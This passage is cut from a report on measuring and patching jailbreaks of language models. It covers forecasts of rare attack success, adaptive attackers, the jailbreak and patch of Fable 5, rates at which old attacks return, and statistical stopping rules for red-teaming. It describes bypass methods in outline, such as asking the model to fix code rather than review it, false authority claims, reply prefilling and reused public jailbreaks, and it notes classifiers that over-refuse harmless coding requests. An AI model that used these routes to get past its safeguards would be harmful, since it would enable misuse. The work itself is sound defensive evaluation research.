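The developer estimates the positive constants C and c from the ten highest scores. The formula has the same form as the Best-of-N law, but it describes the worst prompt in a large collection instead of the share of requests that eventually succeed.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 test prompts. For simplicity, it fits the line to two points instead of ten.

| Prompts this dangerous | −ln Q(n) | Chance of working on each use |
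|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 1 in 178 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 1 in 49 |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by 0.75. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen none succeed, yet the worst of 100,000 similar prompts is forecast to work about once in every 49 uses.

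The overall risk can be high even without such a prompt. If users send n prompts once each, and prompt i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 10,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, this is 63%.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against collections of up to 100,000 prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the misuse tests. Across a wider range of settings, the forecast was too low about a third of the time. This is useful accuracy for events that the test never produced. However, most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful reply, and a real model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller test that accepted any reply containing a key term, 75% of the forecasts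 correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time.

These forecasts, like the older statistical methods, depend on later prompts resembling the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

### An attacker that learns during the attack

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by adapting when the number of attempts stays the same. The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and it had 120 attempts at each harmful behaviour in a standard test set. In one version, its parameters stayed fixed. In the other, it made its attempts in small groups and used the target's replies to update its parameters between groups, returning to its original parameters for each new behaviour.

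The table gives attack success rates averaged over three ways of generating the prompts.

| Target | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 63.7% |
| Average | 55.9% | 72.4% |

The learning attacker also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the behaviours where the fixed one had failed, depending on the set-up. In the one set-up where Hu and colleagues tested many more attempts, the fixed attacker needed about 17 times as many as the learning attacker to match its results. They caution that this multiple may not hold for other attackers and targets.

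Even a perfect fit to the fixed attacker's results would have produced a wrong forecast here. A budget of 120 attempts is not comparable between a fixed attacker and one that improves after each group of attempts, so a developer who states a budget also has to state whether the attacker can learn.

But feedback doesn't always help. Two older methods show the attacker its earlier failures without changing its parameters, and their average success rates were between 5% and 25% depending on the target, far below simple repeated sampling. Most of the changes Hu and colleagues made to their own design also removed nearly all of its advantage.

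In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models and found that successful attacks usually worked within one or two rounds of refinement, so further rounds added little. This may partly reflect the attacker's limits, because its parameters were fixed and the tree search behind many of the successes was only three levels deep. In the set-up Hu and colleagues examined most closely, the fixed attacker also levelled off on the hard behaviours, while the learning attacker kept succeeding on more of them.

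### When the target is more capable than the attacker

An attacker may also fail because the target is too capable for it. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse. Each attacker used up to four automated methods to try to elicit 50 harmful behaviours, and the researchers kept its best result against each target.

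They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and defined the gap between attacker and target as:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

For the typical target, the attack success rate followed:

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The strongest attacker scored about 62% on the exam. The formula gives these predictions for an attacker at that level:

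| Target's exam score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 85% | 5% |

If a developer kept the same automated attacker for several generations of models, the attacker's success rate would therefore fall sharply, even if safety training had not improved. The drop would look like convergence, but it would partly reverse once attackers had a better model.

The formula also shows that a weak attacker's failure can be poor evidence of robustness. Suppose this attacker tries 20 requests on the target that scored 85%. If the requests are independent, it will fail on all of them about 36% of the time. An attacker as capable as the target should succeed on 31% of requests, so it would fail on all 20 less than once in a thousand tests, and such a result would be good evidence that the target is more robust than usual. Google DeepMind's experiment with agent swarms, in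 which only the strongest Gemini model broke the target, fits this pattern.

The capability gap doesn't fully explain how hard a model is to break. Four early Llama models resisted even much stronger attackers, probably because of intensive safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse many harmless requests. In a public contest with human attackers, UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its robustness (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards mainly to companies' investment in them. The contest result is compatible with a capability-gap effect if a more capable model is harder for a weak automated attacker to fool but not much harder for a skilled person.

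Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. The forecast represents a person by a single exam score of 89.8%, although people can use tools and apply what they learn from one attack to the next. The researchers also warn that their formula could fail if someone trains a weak model specifically to attack. *Red-TTT* supports this warning with a 7-billion-parameter model that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far more capable model, on 63.7% of behaviours.

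A change of attacker can also make a newer model look worse. With the two attack methods that Franco used against all three Anthropic models, the success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the later Fable 5.1. But Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, because the original was no longer the strongest available. The increase could come from the target, the attacker or both. Running the old attacker on Fable 5.1 and the new one on Fable 5 would separate the two effects.

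## Whether a patch holds: Fable 5 and the return of known jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic had to fix a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 after the US government imposed export controls that took the model offline. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and the model was back within three weeks. It is hard to know whether such a patch will survive later updates, or stop someone who exploits the same weakness in a different way. Researchers have studied these questions much more thoroughly for ordinary software than for language models.

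### The report that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that its own teams, private companies, the US government and UK AISI had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. (CyberScoop gives the figure as 1,000 hours.)

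According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of 11 June about a report in which its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. On 12 June, after failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

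Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and describes it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

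A second alleged jailbreak, from a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, was circulating publicly at the same time, and some accounts blame it for the order. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information already available elsewhere.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier.

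### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures from those tests.

A high score is unsurprising because Anthropic had just trained the classifier against this technique. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts or how much they varied, which affects what the figure means. If 1% of attempts got through at random, an attacker could keep trying until one worked, but if the same few requests always got through, retrying the others wouldn't help.

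The figure also doesn't cover other ways of asking for the same help. These may be hard to block because programmers ask for such help every day. Moussouris argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing code and checking the repairs. A classifier given only a request to fix some code can't determine whether the person asking is a defender.

Anthropic's account partly supports Moussouris. The company says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how far the classifier has learned to recognise the technique and how far it just blocks more coding requests. Moussouris was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails" after the model returned.

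When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker might therefore get much the same help with the code in Amazon's report after the patch as before it. The patch would matter more if someone used the technique to get something that only Fable 5 could provide.

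### Was it a dangerous failure?

Anthropic's case that the failure was minor depends on how it sets its classifiers. They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this zone of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak gets help with something in the safety margin, or sometimes with an ambiguous request.
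- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in the first group. Its main evidence was that weaker models could do the same things. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

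Officials disagreed. One told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

It is reasonable to take the bypass seriously because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a technique that gets past the classifiers on easy bugs might also work on bugs that no other model can find. Amazon's researchers used vulnerabilities that were already known or that they had planted themselves, so their test could hardly have shown whether it does. Anthropic's comparison with other models shows that the outputs in the report were harmless enough, but not what else the technique could have produced.

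Anthropic classifies as low-risk the discovery of vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but it classifies exploit development as high-risk and says it wants to block it. The exploit demonstration therefore means that the safeguards failed by Anthropic's own policy in at least one case, even if the result gave an attacker nothing new.

Many security professionals thought the government had overreacted. Dozens signed an open letter asking it to lift the controls, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive. These objections are good reasons to doubt that the response was proportionate, but they don't show how far the technique could have been taken.

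### Four criteria for severity

The dispute was difficult to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
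| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work and remains confidential | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers can raise the result if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Amazon's finding would presumably get level 0, based on Anthropic's evidence.

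Under this system, a jailbreak's severity can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, since every scanner detects the flaw. Severity can also rise, for instance when someone publishes a confidential technique. A developer who left a jailbreak unfixed because it was hard to find would then have to reassess it.

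Capability gain is measured against other available models, so if several companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them scores low because it adds little to what attackers can already do. Every developer could then report only minor jailbreaks even though attackers had access to much more dangerous help than before. The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a fall in average severity could come from weaker safeguards elsewhere.

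### Tests of Fable 5 after the patch

Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned. By early December, the company had apparently published no results from the programme, which could mean that participants found little or that Anthropic kept their reports private.

FAR.AI's tests came four weeks after the return. Its researchers split existing jailbreaks into components and built a toolkit that recombined them automatically. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and FAR.AI found none for Fable 5. An attack that cost an estimated $58 to find worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. Some of the successful components came from public forums and code repositories.

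This is broader evidence than Anthropic's 99% figure, and it suggests that the patched Fable 5 resists many combinations of known techniques. But the headline figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some of the models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also deliberately left out some attacks, and a technique that worked only on requests to repair code would not meet its definition of "universal".

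Since then, Anthropic has loosened the biology classifier and released Fable 5.1. A developer has to check old patches after changes like these, because an update meant to reduce false alarms could also make an old attack work again.

### Three ways a failure can return

People often say that a jailbreak "came back" without distinguishing three different events, each of which needs its own measure.

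| What happened | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The same attack works again | The share of attacks blocked by the previous version that work on the new one |
| A variant of the attack works | The success rate of new variants before and after the patch |
| Someone else finds the failure independently | The share of one group's failures that another group also finds, within a stated time and without being told |

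The first measure shows whether an update has undone earlier work. The second shows how much of the underlying weakness the patch covers. The third can help estimate how many failures remain and how soon an attacker might find one the developer already knows about.

### When the same attack works again

To measure this kind of return, a developer needs to record the result of each old attack on each version, because totals can hide reopened failures. Suppose version 6 of a model blocks 95 of 100 old attacks and version 7 blocks 96. The total is slightly better, but if three of the four attacks that work on version 7 had failed against version 6, the update has reopened 3 of 95 patched failures, or about 3%. The developer also needs to repeat each attack the same number of times on both versions, since an attack that works once in fifty tries will often fail ten times in a row and look fixed.

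The best public figures on old attacks are totals of how many work on each model. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and runs all of them against each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

That is a large improvement, though some of it may come from Fable 5's unusually wide safety margin. Hall also warns that the Fable 5 test ended early, when Anthropic suspended access, and expects the number to rise. The catalogue's size isn't public, so we can't calculate a rate from the 11. The totals also don't show whether the 11 were among the 91 that worked on Opus 4.8. If some weren't, Fable 5 was vulnerable to attacks that its predecessor had resisted.

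*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* contains a possible example of an old weakness returning. Franco tried an attack that rewrites each harmful request in a more persuasive form, without feedback from the target model. It worked on 33 of 7,826 requests against Fable 5 and on 597 against the later Fable 5.1. Franco also changed the attacking model between the two tests, which may explain some of the increase. Running the saved prompts from the Fable 5 test on Fable 5.1 would show whether attacks that Fable 5 blocked now work.

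Sometimes an attack still works because the developer never fixed it. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on 100% of the requests.

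| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Text inserted at the start of the model's reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The old attack required the fewest resources of the three and worked at least as well as the others. DeepSeek could have caught it before release by replaying public jailbreaks. Doing so matters more for a model whose parameters people can download, because DeepSeek can't patch their copies.

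Jailbreaks can also stay in circulation for a long time. For the study *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective had a 95% success rate against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. A developer therefore has no obvious date after which it can stop replaying old attacks.

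OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a better way to use old attacks. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's biology safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them in between. The exchange produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI kept the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against its monitoring systems and tested later versions of the monitors on them.

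Some of those fixes changed how OpenAI had configured the product, because harmful material could enter or leave it without passing through moderation. Someone can undo a configuration fix by changing a setting, even if nobody retrains the model. The replay therefore has to cover the whole product and run again after any change to it.

### When a variant works

A patch that blocks one attack may leave the underlying weakness in place. In July 2025, CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. They looked useless to an attacker at first, but CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination gained control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Removing any one link from such a chain makes a replay of the original attack fail, but an attacker may be able to use the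 remaining links in a different chain.

The 2024 paper *Rapid Response*, by Peng, Michael and others, tested whether developers could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Its strongest method worked as follows:

1. The developer observes a successful jailbreak.
2. A language model writes many similar attacks. The paper calls this proliferation.
3. The developer trains an input classifier to block them.

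With one example of each jailbreak strategy, this reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks similar to the examples, and by a factor of more than 15 on attacks that differed more from them. If both kinds had worked 60% of the time before the patch, the similar attacks would work less than 0.25% of the time afterwards, and the others less than 4%.

Both are large improvements from very little data, which is a good reason to patch quickly. But the second rate is up to sixteen times the first, so a developer who tested only close copies could greatly overestimate how well the patch would hold. The test variants should come from a held-out attacker, ideally one who knows that the classifier has changed.

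Anthropic also relies on quick fixes, but it has not published how often variants of the Amazon technique succeeded before and after the patch. Those rates would be much more informative about the patch than the 99% figure is.

In ordinary software, attackers often exploit variants of old flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious vulnerabilities, studied the 24 zero-days (flaws exploited before a patch is available) that attackers were known to have used in 2020. Six of them, or 25%, were closely related to flaws that were already public. For 2022, Google counted 17 of 41, or 41%.

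These percentages are shares of new attacks, so they don't mean that 41% of patches failed. If developers had patched 2,000 flaws and attackers had found ways around 17 of the patches, only 0.85% of the patches would have failed. A developer can use the share of patches that fail to judge how well its patches work, and the share of new attacks that are variants to see how much it could gain from better patches.

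Developers might have prevented a quarter of the known 2020 zero-day attacks that Project Zero studied if they had looked for related flaws when they fixed the original ones. Mozilla made a broader fix of this kind when it froze prototypes in Firefox.

### When someone else finds it

Rescorla's doubts about publishing software flaws depended on two people rarely finding the same one.

Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), measured how often people independently find the same flaw, using Microsoft's security bulletins, which credit those who report each one. Of 182 credited vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders. Ozment checked each case by reading the finders' public reports or writing to them, to rule out people who had worked together.

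The true rate was probably higher. A second finder could appear in the data only if they reported the flaw before Microsoft released the patch. Microsoft usually took less than three months to release one, and rarely more than seven. It may also have left some finders out.

Two later studies, both published in 2017, estimated rates for a full year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent finders within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile, and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year.

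The first two results are closer than they look. If flaws were rediscovered at a constant rate, 7.7% in three months would be about 27% in a year, and 7.7% in seven months would be about 13%. The 15% to 20% from *Taking Stock* falls between those two figures.

RAND's figure is probably lower because of the flaws it studied. People who keep a stockpile want flaws that nobody else will find, whereas bug reports include many that are easy to find. RAND also counted only public disclosures, so it would have missed rediscoveries that other groups kept secret. There may be no single rediscovery rate even for software, since the rate depends on who is looking and what they are looking for.

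### What overlap says about the remaining failures

Rediscovery can give a rough estimate of how many failures exist. Suppose team A finds n_A failures and team B independently finds n_B, with m in common. If B's finds are a random sample of all N failures, the share of them that A also found should be about the same as A's share of the whole:

m / n_B ≈ n_A / N, so N ≈ (n_A × n_B) / m

Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations by catching, marking and recatching animals.

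If team A finds 40 jailbreaks, team B finds 30, and 12 of them are the same, the estimated total is 100. The teams have found 58 different jailbreaks between them, so about 42 remain. If only two are the same, the estimated total is 600, of which the teams have found 68. More overlap therefore suggests a smaller total. The Good–Turing estimate relies on similar information.

A small pool of failures helps the developer because each patch removes a noticeable part of it. But high rediscovery also means that attackers are likely to find any known failure the developer leaves unpatched. When rediscovery is low, others are less likely to find a particular failure, but patching failures one at a time does little to reduce the total.

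All this depends on the teams searching independently, but attackers often share methods. Ozment writes that people can find the same software flaws because they use similar tools, search the same small part of a program, or all start looking for a newly discovered type of flaw. Jailbreak testers have the same habits, and they can copy prompts from one another online.

When both teams use the same method, the formula can greatly underestimate the pool. Suppose a model has 500 failures, but the teams share a toolkit that can find only 20 of them. If each team finds 15 of those 20 at random, they will have about 11 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 20. The teams would appear to have nearly finished because of the high overlap, even though their toolkit could not find the other 480 failures.

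A shared method can also make the pool look too large. Suppose both teams use an automated attacker that rewords a single trick at random, and each records 200 successful prompts. If only one prompt appears on both lists, the formula gives 40,000. But all of these prompts may depend on one weakness, which a single patch could remove. The developer can make such an overestimate less likely by grouping prompts by the weakness they exploit before counting, though deciding which prompts belong together takes judgement.

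The estimate is also unreliable when the teams use completely different methods. If one team attacks only biology safeguards and the other only cybersecurity safeguards, they might find nothing in common even if few failures exist. The estimate is most useful when both teams could have found any of the failures and neither knows what the other has tried.

### What nobody has measured for jailbreaks

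No published study appears to give a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks comparable to the software figures. Nobody seems to have measured what share of patched jailbreaks return after later training, or what share of new jailbreaks are variants of patched ones. The available evidence consists of replay totals such as 0DIN's, individual cases such as DeepSeek's, and experiments on how well patches block variants.

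The software rates are a poor substitute. A jailbreak is often a few paragraphs of ordinary language that anyone can copy and adjust, which could make rediscovery more common than in software. But people can word an attack in so many ways that two testers may rarely record the same one. Patching also cuts the measurement short, as it did in Ozment's study, because nobody can rediscover a failure on a model that no longer has it.

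Developers could measure rediscovery by having two teams attack the same frozen version of a model without sharing results. Some of the data may already exist, since bug bounty programmes have to identify duplicate reports before deciding whom to pay. Anthropic and 0DIN could publish the share of valid reports that independently repeat an earlier one, and the time between the two, without revealing how the jailbreaks work.

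## How a stopping rule could be written

Published train-and-patch pipelines often stop when they reach a quota or use up a budget. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with prompts that another model composed from lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics. They used the results to retrain both the model and the reward model that scores its answers during training. The search ends once it has found 4,000 vulnerabilities or made 15,000 attempts.

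A quota of 4,000 vulnerabilities is a reasonable way to collect training data, but meeting it doesn't show that the model is stable, since a weaker model meets it sooner. In the first search, 63.5% of attempts found a vulnerability, so finding 4,000 would take about 6,300 attempts. In a second round, after the repair, the rate was 4.3%, so the search would reach its limit of 15,000 attempts after finding about 645.

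Liang and colleagues argue that removing the remaining failures would typically make a model too cautious. In an experiment that supports this, leaving out the training data meant to prevent false refusals raised the model's safety score on a jailbreak benchmark from 97% to 99%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 10% to 19%. *ARES* covers only single-turn text prompts built from its own lists, so the 4.3% rate is weak evidence of how the model would do against other attackers.

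A fixed budget is more informative if the developer records what the search found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a fixed number of queries, but reports how many distinct failures the search confirmed per unit of time, how severe they were, whether they recurred in independent trials and how much they differed from known attacks.

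### Weighing the cost of more testing

Software engineers have a theory of when to stop that compares costs. More testing costs money and delays the release, but fixing a failure after release usually costs more than fixing it before. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, credit Okumoto and Goel with the first release policy based on this comparison, which dates from 1980. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, give the total expected cost as:

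C(T) = c₁m(T) + c₂[m(t) − m(T)] + c₃T

Here T is the release time, t is the end of the product's life, and m(T) is the expected number of failures found by time T. Fixing a failure costs c₁ during testing and c₂ after release, and each hour of testing costs c₃.

The total is lowest when another hour of testing saves exactly what it costs:

expected failures found in the next hour × (c₂ − c₁) = c₃

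In the Goel–Okumoto model, the expected number found per hour is abe^(−bT), so the best release time is:

T = (1/b) × ln[ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃]

If even the first hour would cost more than it saves, the cheapest policy is not to test at all.

The earlier example has a model with 200 failures, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being found in any tester-hour. We also assume that a tester-hour costs $100.

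| Saving from each failure found before release | Best amount of testing | Failures left at release |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | None | 200 |
| $10,000 | 6,900 hours | 100 |
| $100,000 | 30,000 hours | 10 |
| $1 million | 53,000 hours | 1 |

The best time to stop depends heavily on how much harm a missed failure would do, and it can be right to stop while many failures remain. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) demonstrates a rule by Dalal and Mallows that doesn't require the developer to know the total number of bugs. In a simulation with 1,250 bugs, where finding a bug early saved only a fifth of the cost of a day's testing, the rule ended testing after 82 days with 261 bugs left.

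The harm from a missed jailbreak is very hard to estimate. Huang and Lyu put the cost of fixing an ordinary software error after release at about ten times the cost during testing. A jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen could do more harm than all the others combined, and most of that harm would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own losses would therefore stop too early.

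The basic theory, like the growth model it uses, assumes perfect fixes. In *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, Dalal and McIntosh (1994) call the assumption that code stays frozen during testing "usually unwarranted" and develop a framework for systems that change.

Huang and Lyu also consider having the developer pay for a better testing tool when a discovery curve flattens. This is worthwhile if finding the extra failures saves more than the tool costs. A low rate of discovery may therefore be a reason to change the attacker rather than end the cycle.

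### Testing until a round is clean

Suppose a developer tests a model in rounds and releases it after the first round without a failure. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of passing at least one of ten is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If 1% of attacks on a model succeed, there is about a 20% chance that a round of 160 independent attacks will all fail. Patching between rounds doesn't rule out such a lucky pass, because the odds stay the same if the patches make no difference. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes the extreme case from ordinary statistics, in which someone who keeps checking a p-value is certain to get a significant result eventually, even when there is no real effect.

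Requiring several clean rounds in a row would help if the rounds were independent, because the unsafe model would then pass three in a row only 0.8% of the time. But if the same attackers try the same ideas each round, a model that passes once will probably pass again, and its chance of passing all three could stay close to 20%. In an illustrative calculation in *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), misjudging the correlation between tests by a factor of two changed the outcome more than requiring one more or one fewer pass.

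Stricter requirements also reject more safe models. But a lenient test is especially risky when most candidates are unsafe, which may be the case early in a cycle. Suppose 5 of 100 candidates are safe, and a test passes 90% of the safe ones and 5% of the unsafe ones. On average, 4.5 safe candidates and 4.75 unsafe ones will pass, so more than half of those that pass are unsafe.

The simplest correction is to fix the number of rounds in advance and divide the acceptable error among them. With ten rounds and a total error of 5%, an unsafe model may have at most a 0.5% chance of passing each one. If "unsafe" means that at least 1% of attacks succeed, each round needs 528 attacks, all of which must fail, compared with 299 for a single round at 5%. The attacks within a round must be independent, but this correction works even if the rounds are correlated.

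A sequential test instead lets the developer check the results after every attack. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such tests in terms of a gambler betting against a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that at least 1% of attacks on a frozen model succeed. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on every attack:

- After a failed attack, the money is multiplied by 0.998/0.99, a gain of about 0.8%.
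- After a successful attack, the money is multiplied by 0.2.

If exactly 1% of attacks succeed, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1. If more succeed, the gambler loses on average. In both cases, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of approving an unsafe model. Reaching $20 takes 373 attacks if they all fail, and each success adds another 200 failed attacks to the number needed.

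The number of attacks required depends heavily on the choice of sequential test. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general bound, which allows the test to end in either approval or rejection. Under its formula, approving a model at the same 1% limit would take about 32,000 attacks without a success.

| Test | Failed attacks needed, with no successes |
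|---|---|
| One round | 299 |
| Ten rounds | 528 in the round that passes |
| Betting test, checked after every attack | 373 |
| General sequential bound, checked after every attack | About 32,000 |

If the developer retrains the model, the betting test has to start again at $1, and the acceptable error has to cover all the versions together. One way is to allow an error of 2.5% for the first version and halve it for each new version. The total never exceeds 5%, however many versions there are, and each new version needs about 86 more failed attacks than the last.

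None of these methods corrects for attackers who are weak or have stopped trying. *Adaptive auditing* also lets testers choose where to look next based on earlier results, and its tests sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. But the link it proves between the auditor's result and the model's robustness holds only if the search strategy is powerful enough.

### An illustrative rule

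*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) recommends setting the release conditions for a feature before building it, and rerunning every earlier test after each change. If the conditions aren't set in advance, a developer with a deadline can look at the results and decide they are good enough.

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. It is meant to support the claim that fewer than 5% of skilled outsiders could find a severe jailbreak in 40 hours.

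| Part of the rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Attacker and budget | Skilled people outside the company, each with 40 hours, $1,000 for computing and the best AI models available to the public |
| Severity | A failure counts if it scores at least 2 on the 0-to-4 scale that Anthropic drafted with its partners |
| Before the final test | The regular red team finds fewer than 2 new severe failures per 1,000 hours, over at least 2,000 hours, and every old attack fails in a replay |
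| False refusals | The model refuses at most 0.1% of everyday requests and 2% of harmless requests close to the forbidden subjects |
| Final test | 72 people who have never attacked the system work separately on a frozen version, and none finds a severe jailbreak |
| Recorded effort | A tester without a success counts towards the 72 only after using all 40 hours, but a success counts at any time |
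| Number of final tests | At most two, each with new people |
| Reopening | A new or retrained model, a changed safeguard, a new tool, a stronger attacking model or a severe jailbreak reported from outside |

The developer uses the discovery rate only to decide when to run the final test. That test takes 2,880 hours, about as many as Anthropic's first bounty, so the developer shouldn't run it on a version that its own staff can still easily break.

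The rule needs 72 people because it allows two final tests. If 5% of such people could break the model, the chance that all 72 would fail is 0.95⁷², or just under 2.5%. The chance of wrongly passing the model in either of two tests is therefore at most 5%. If the rule allowed only one test, about 60 people would be enough.

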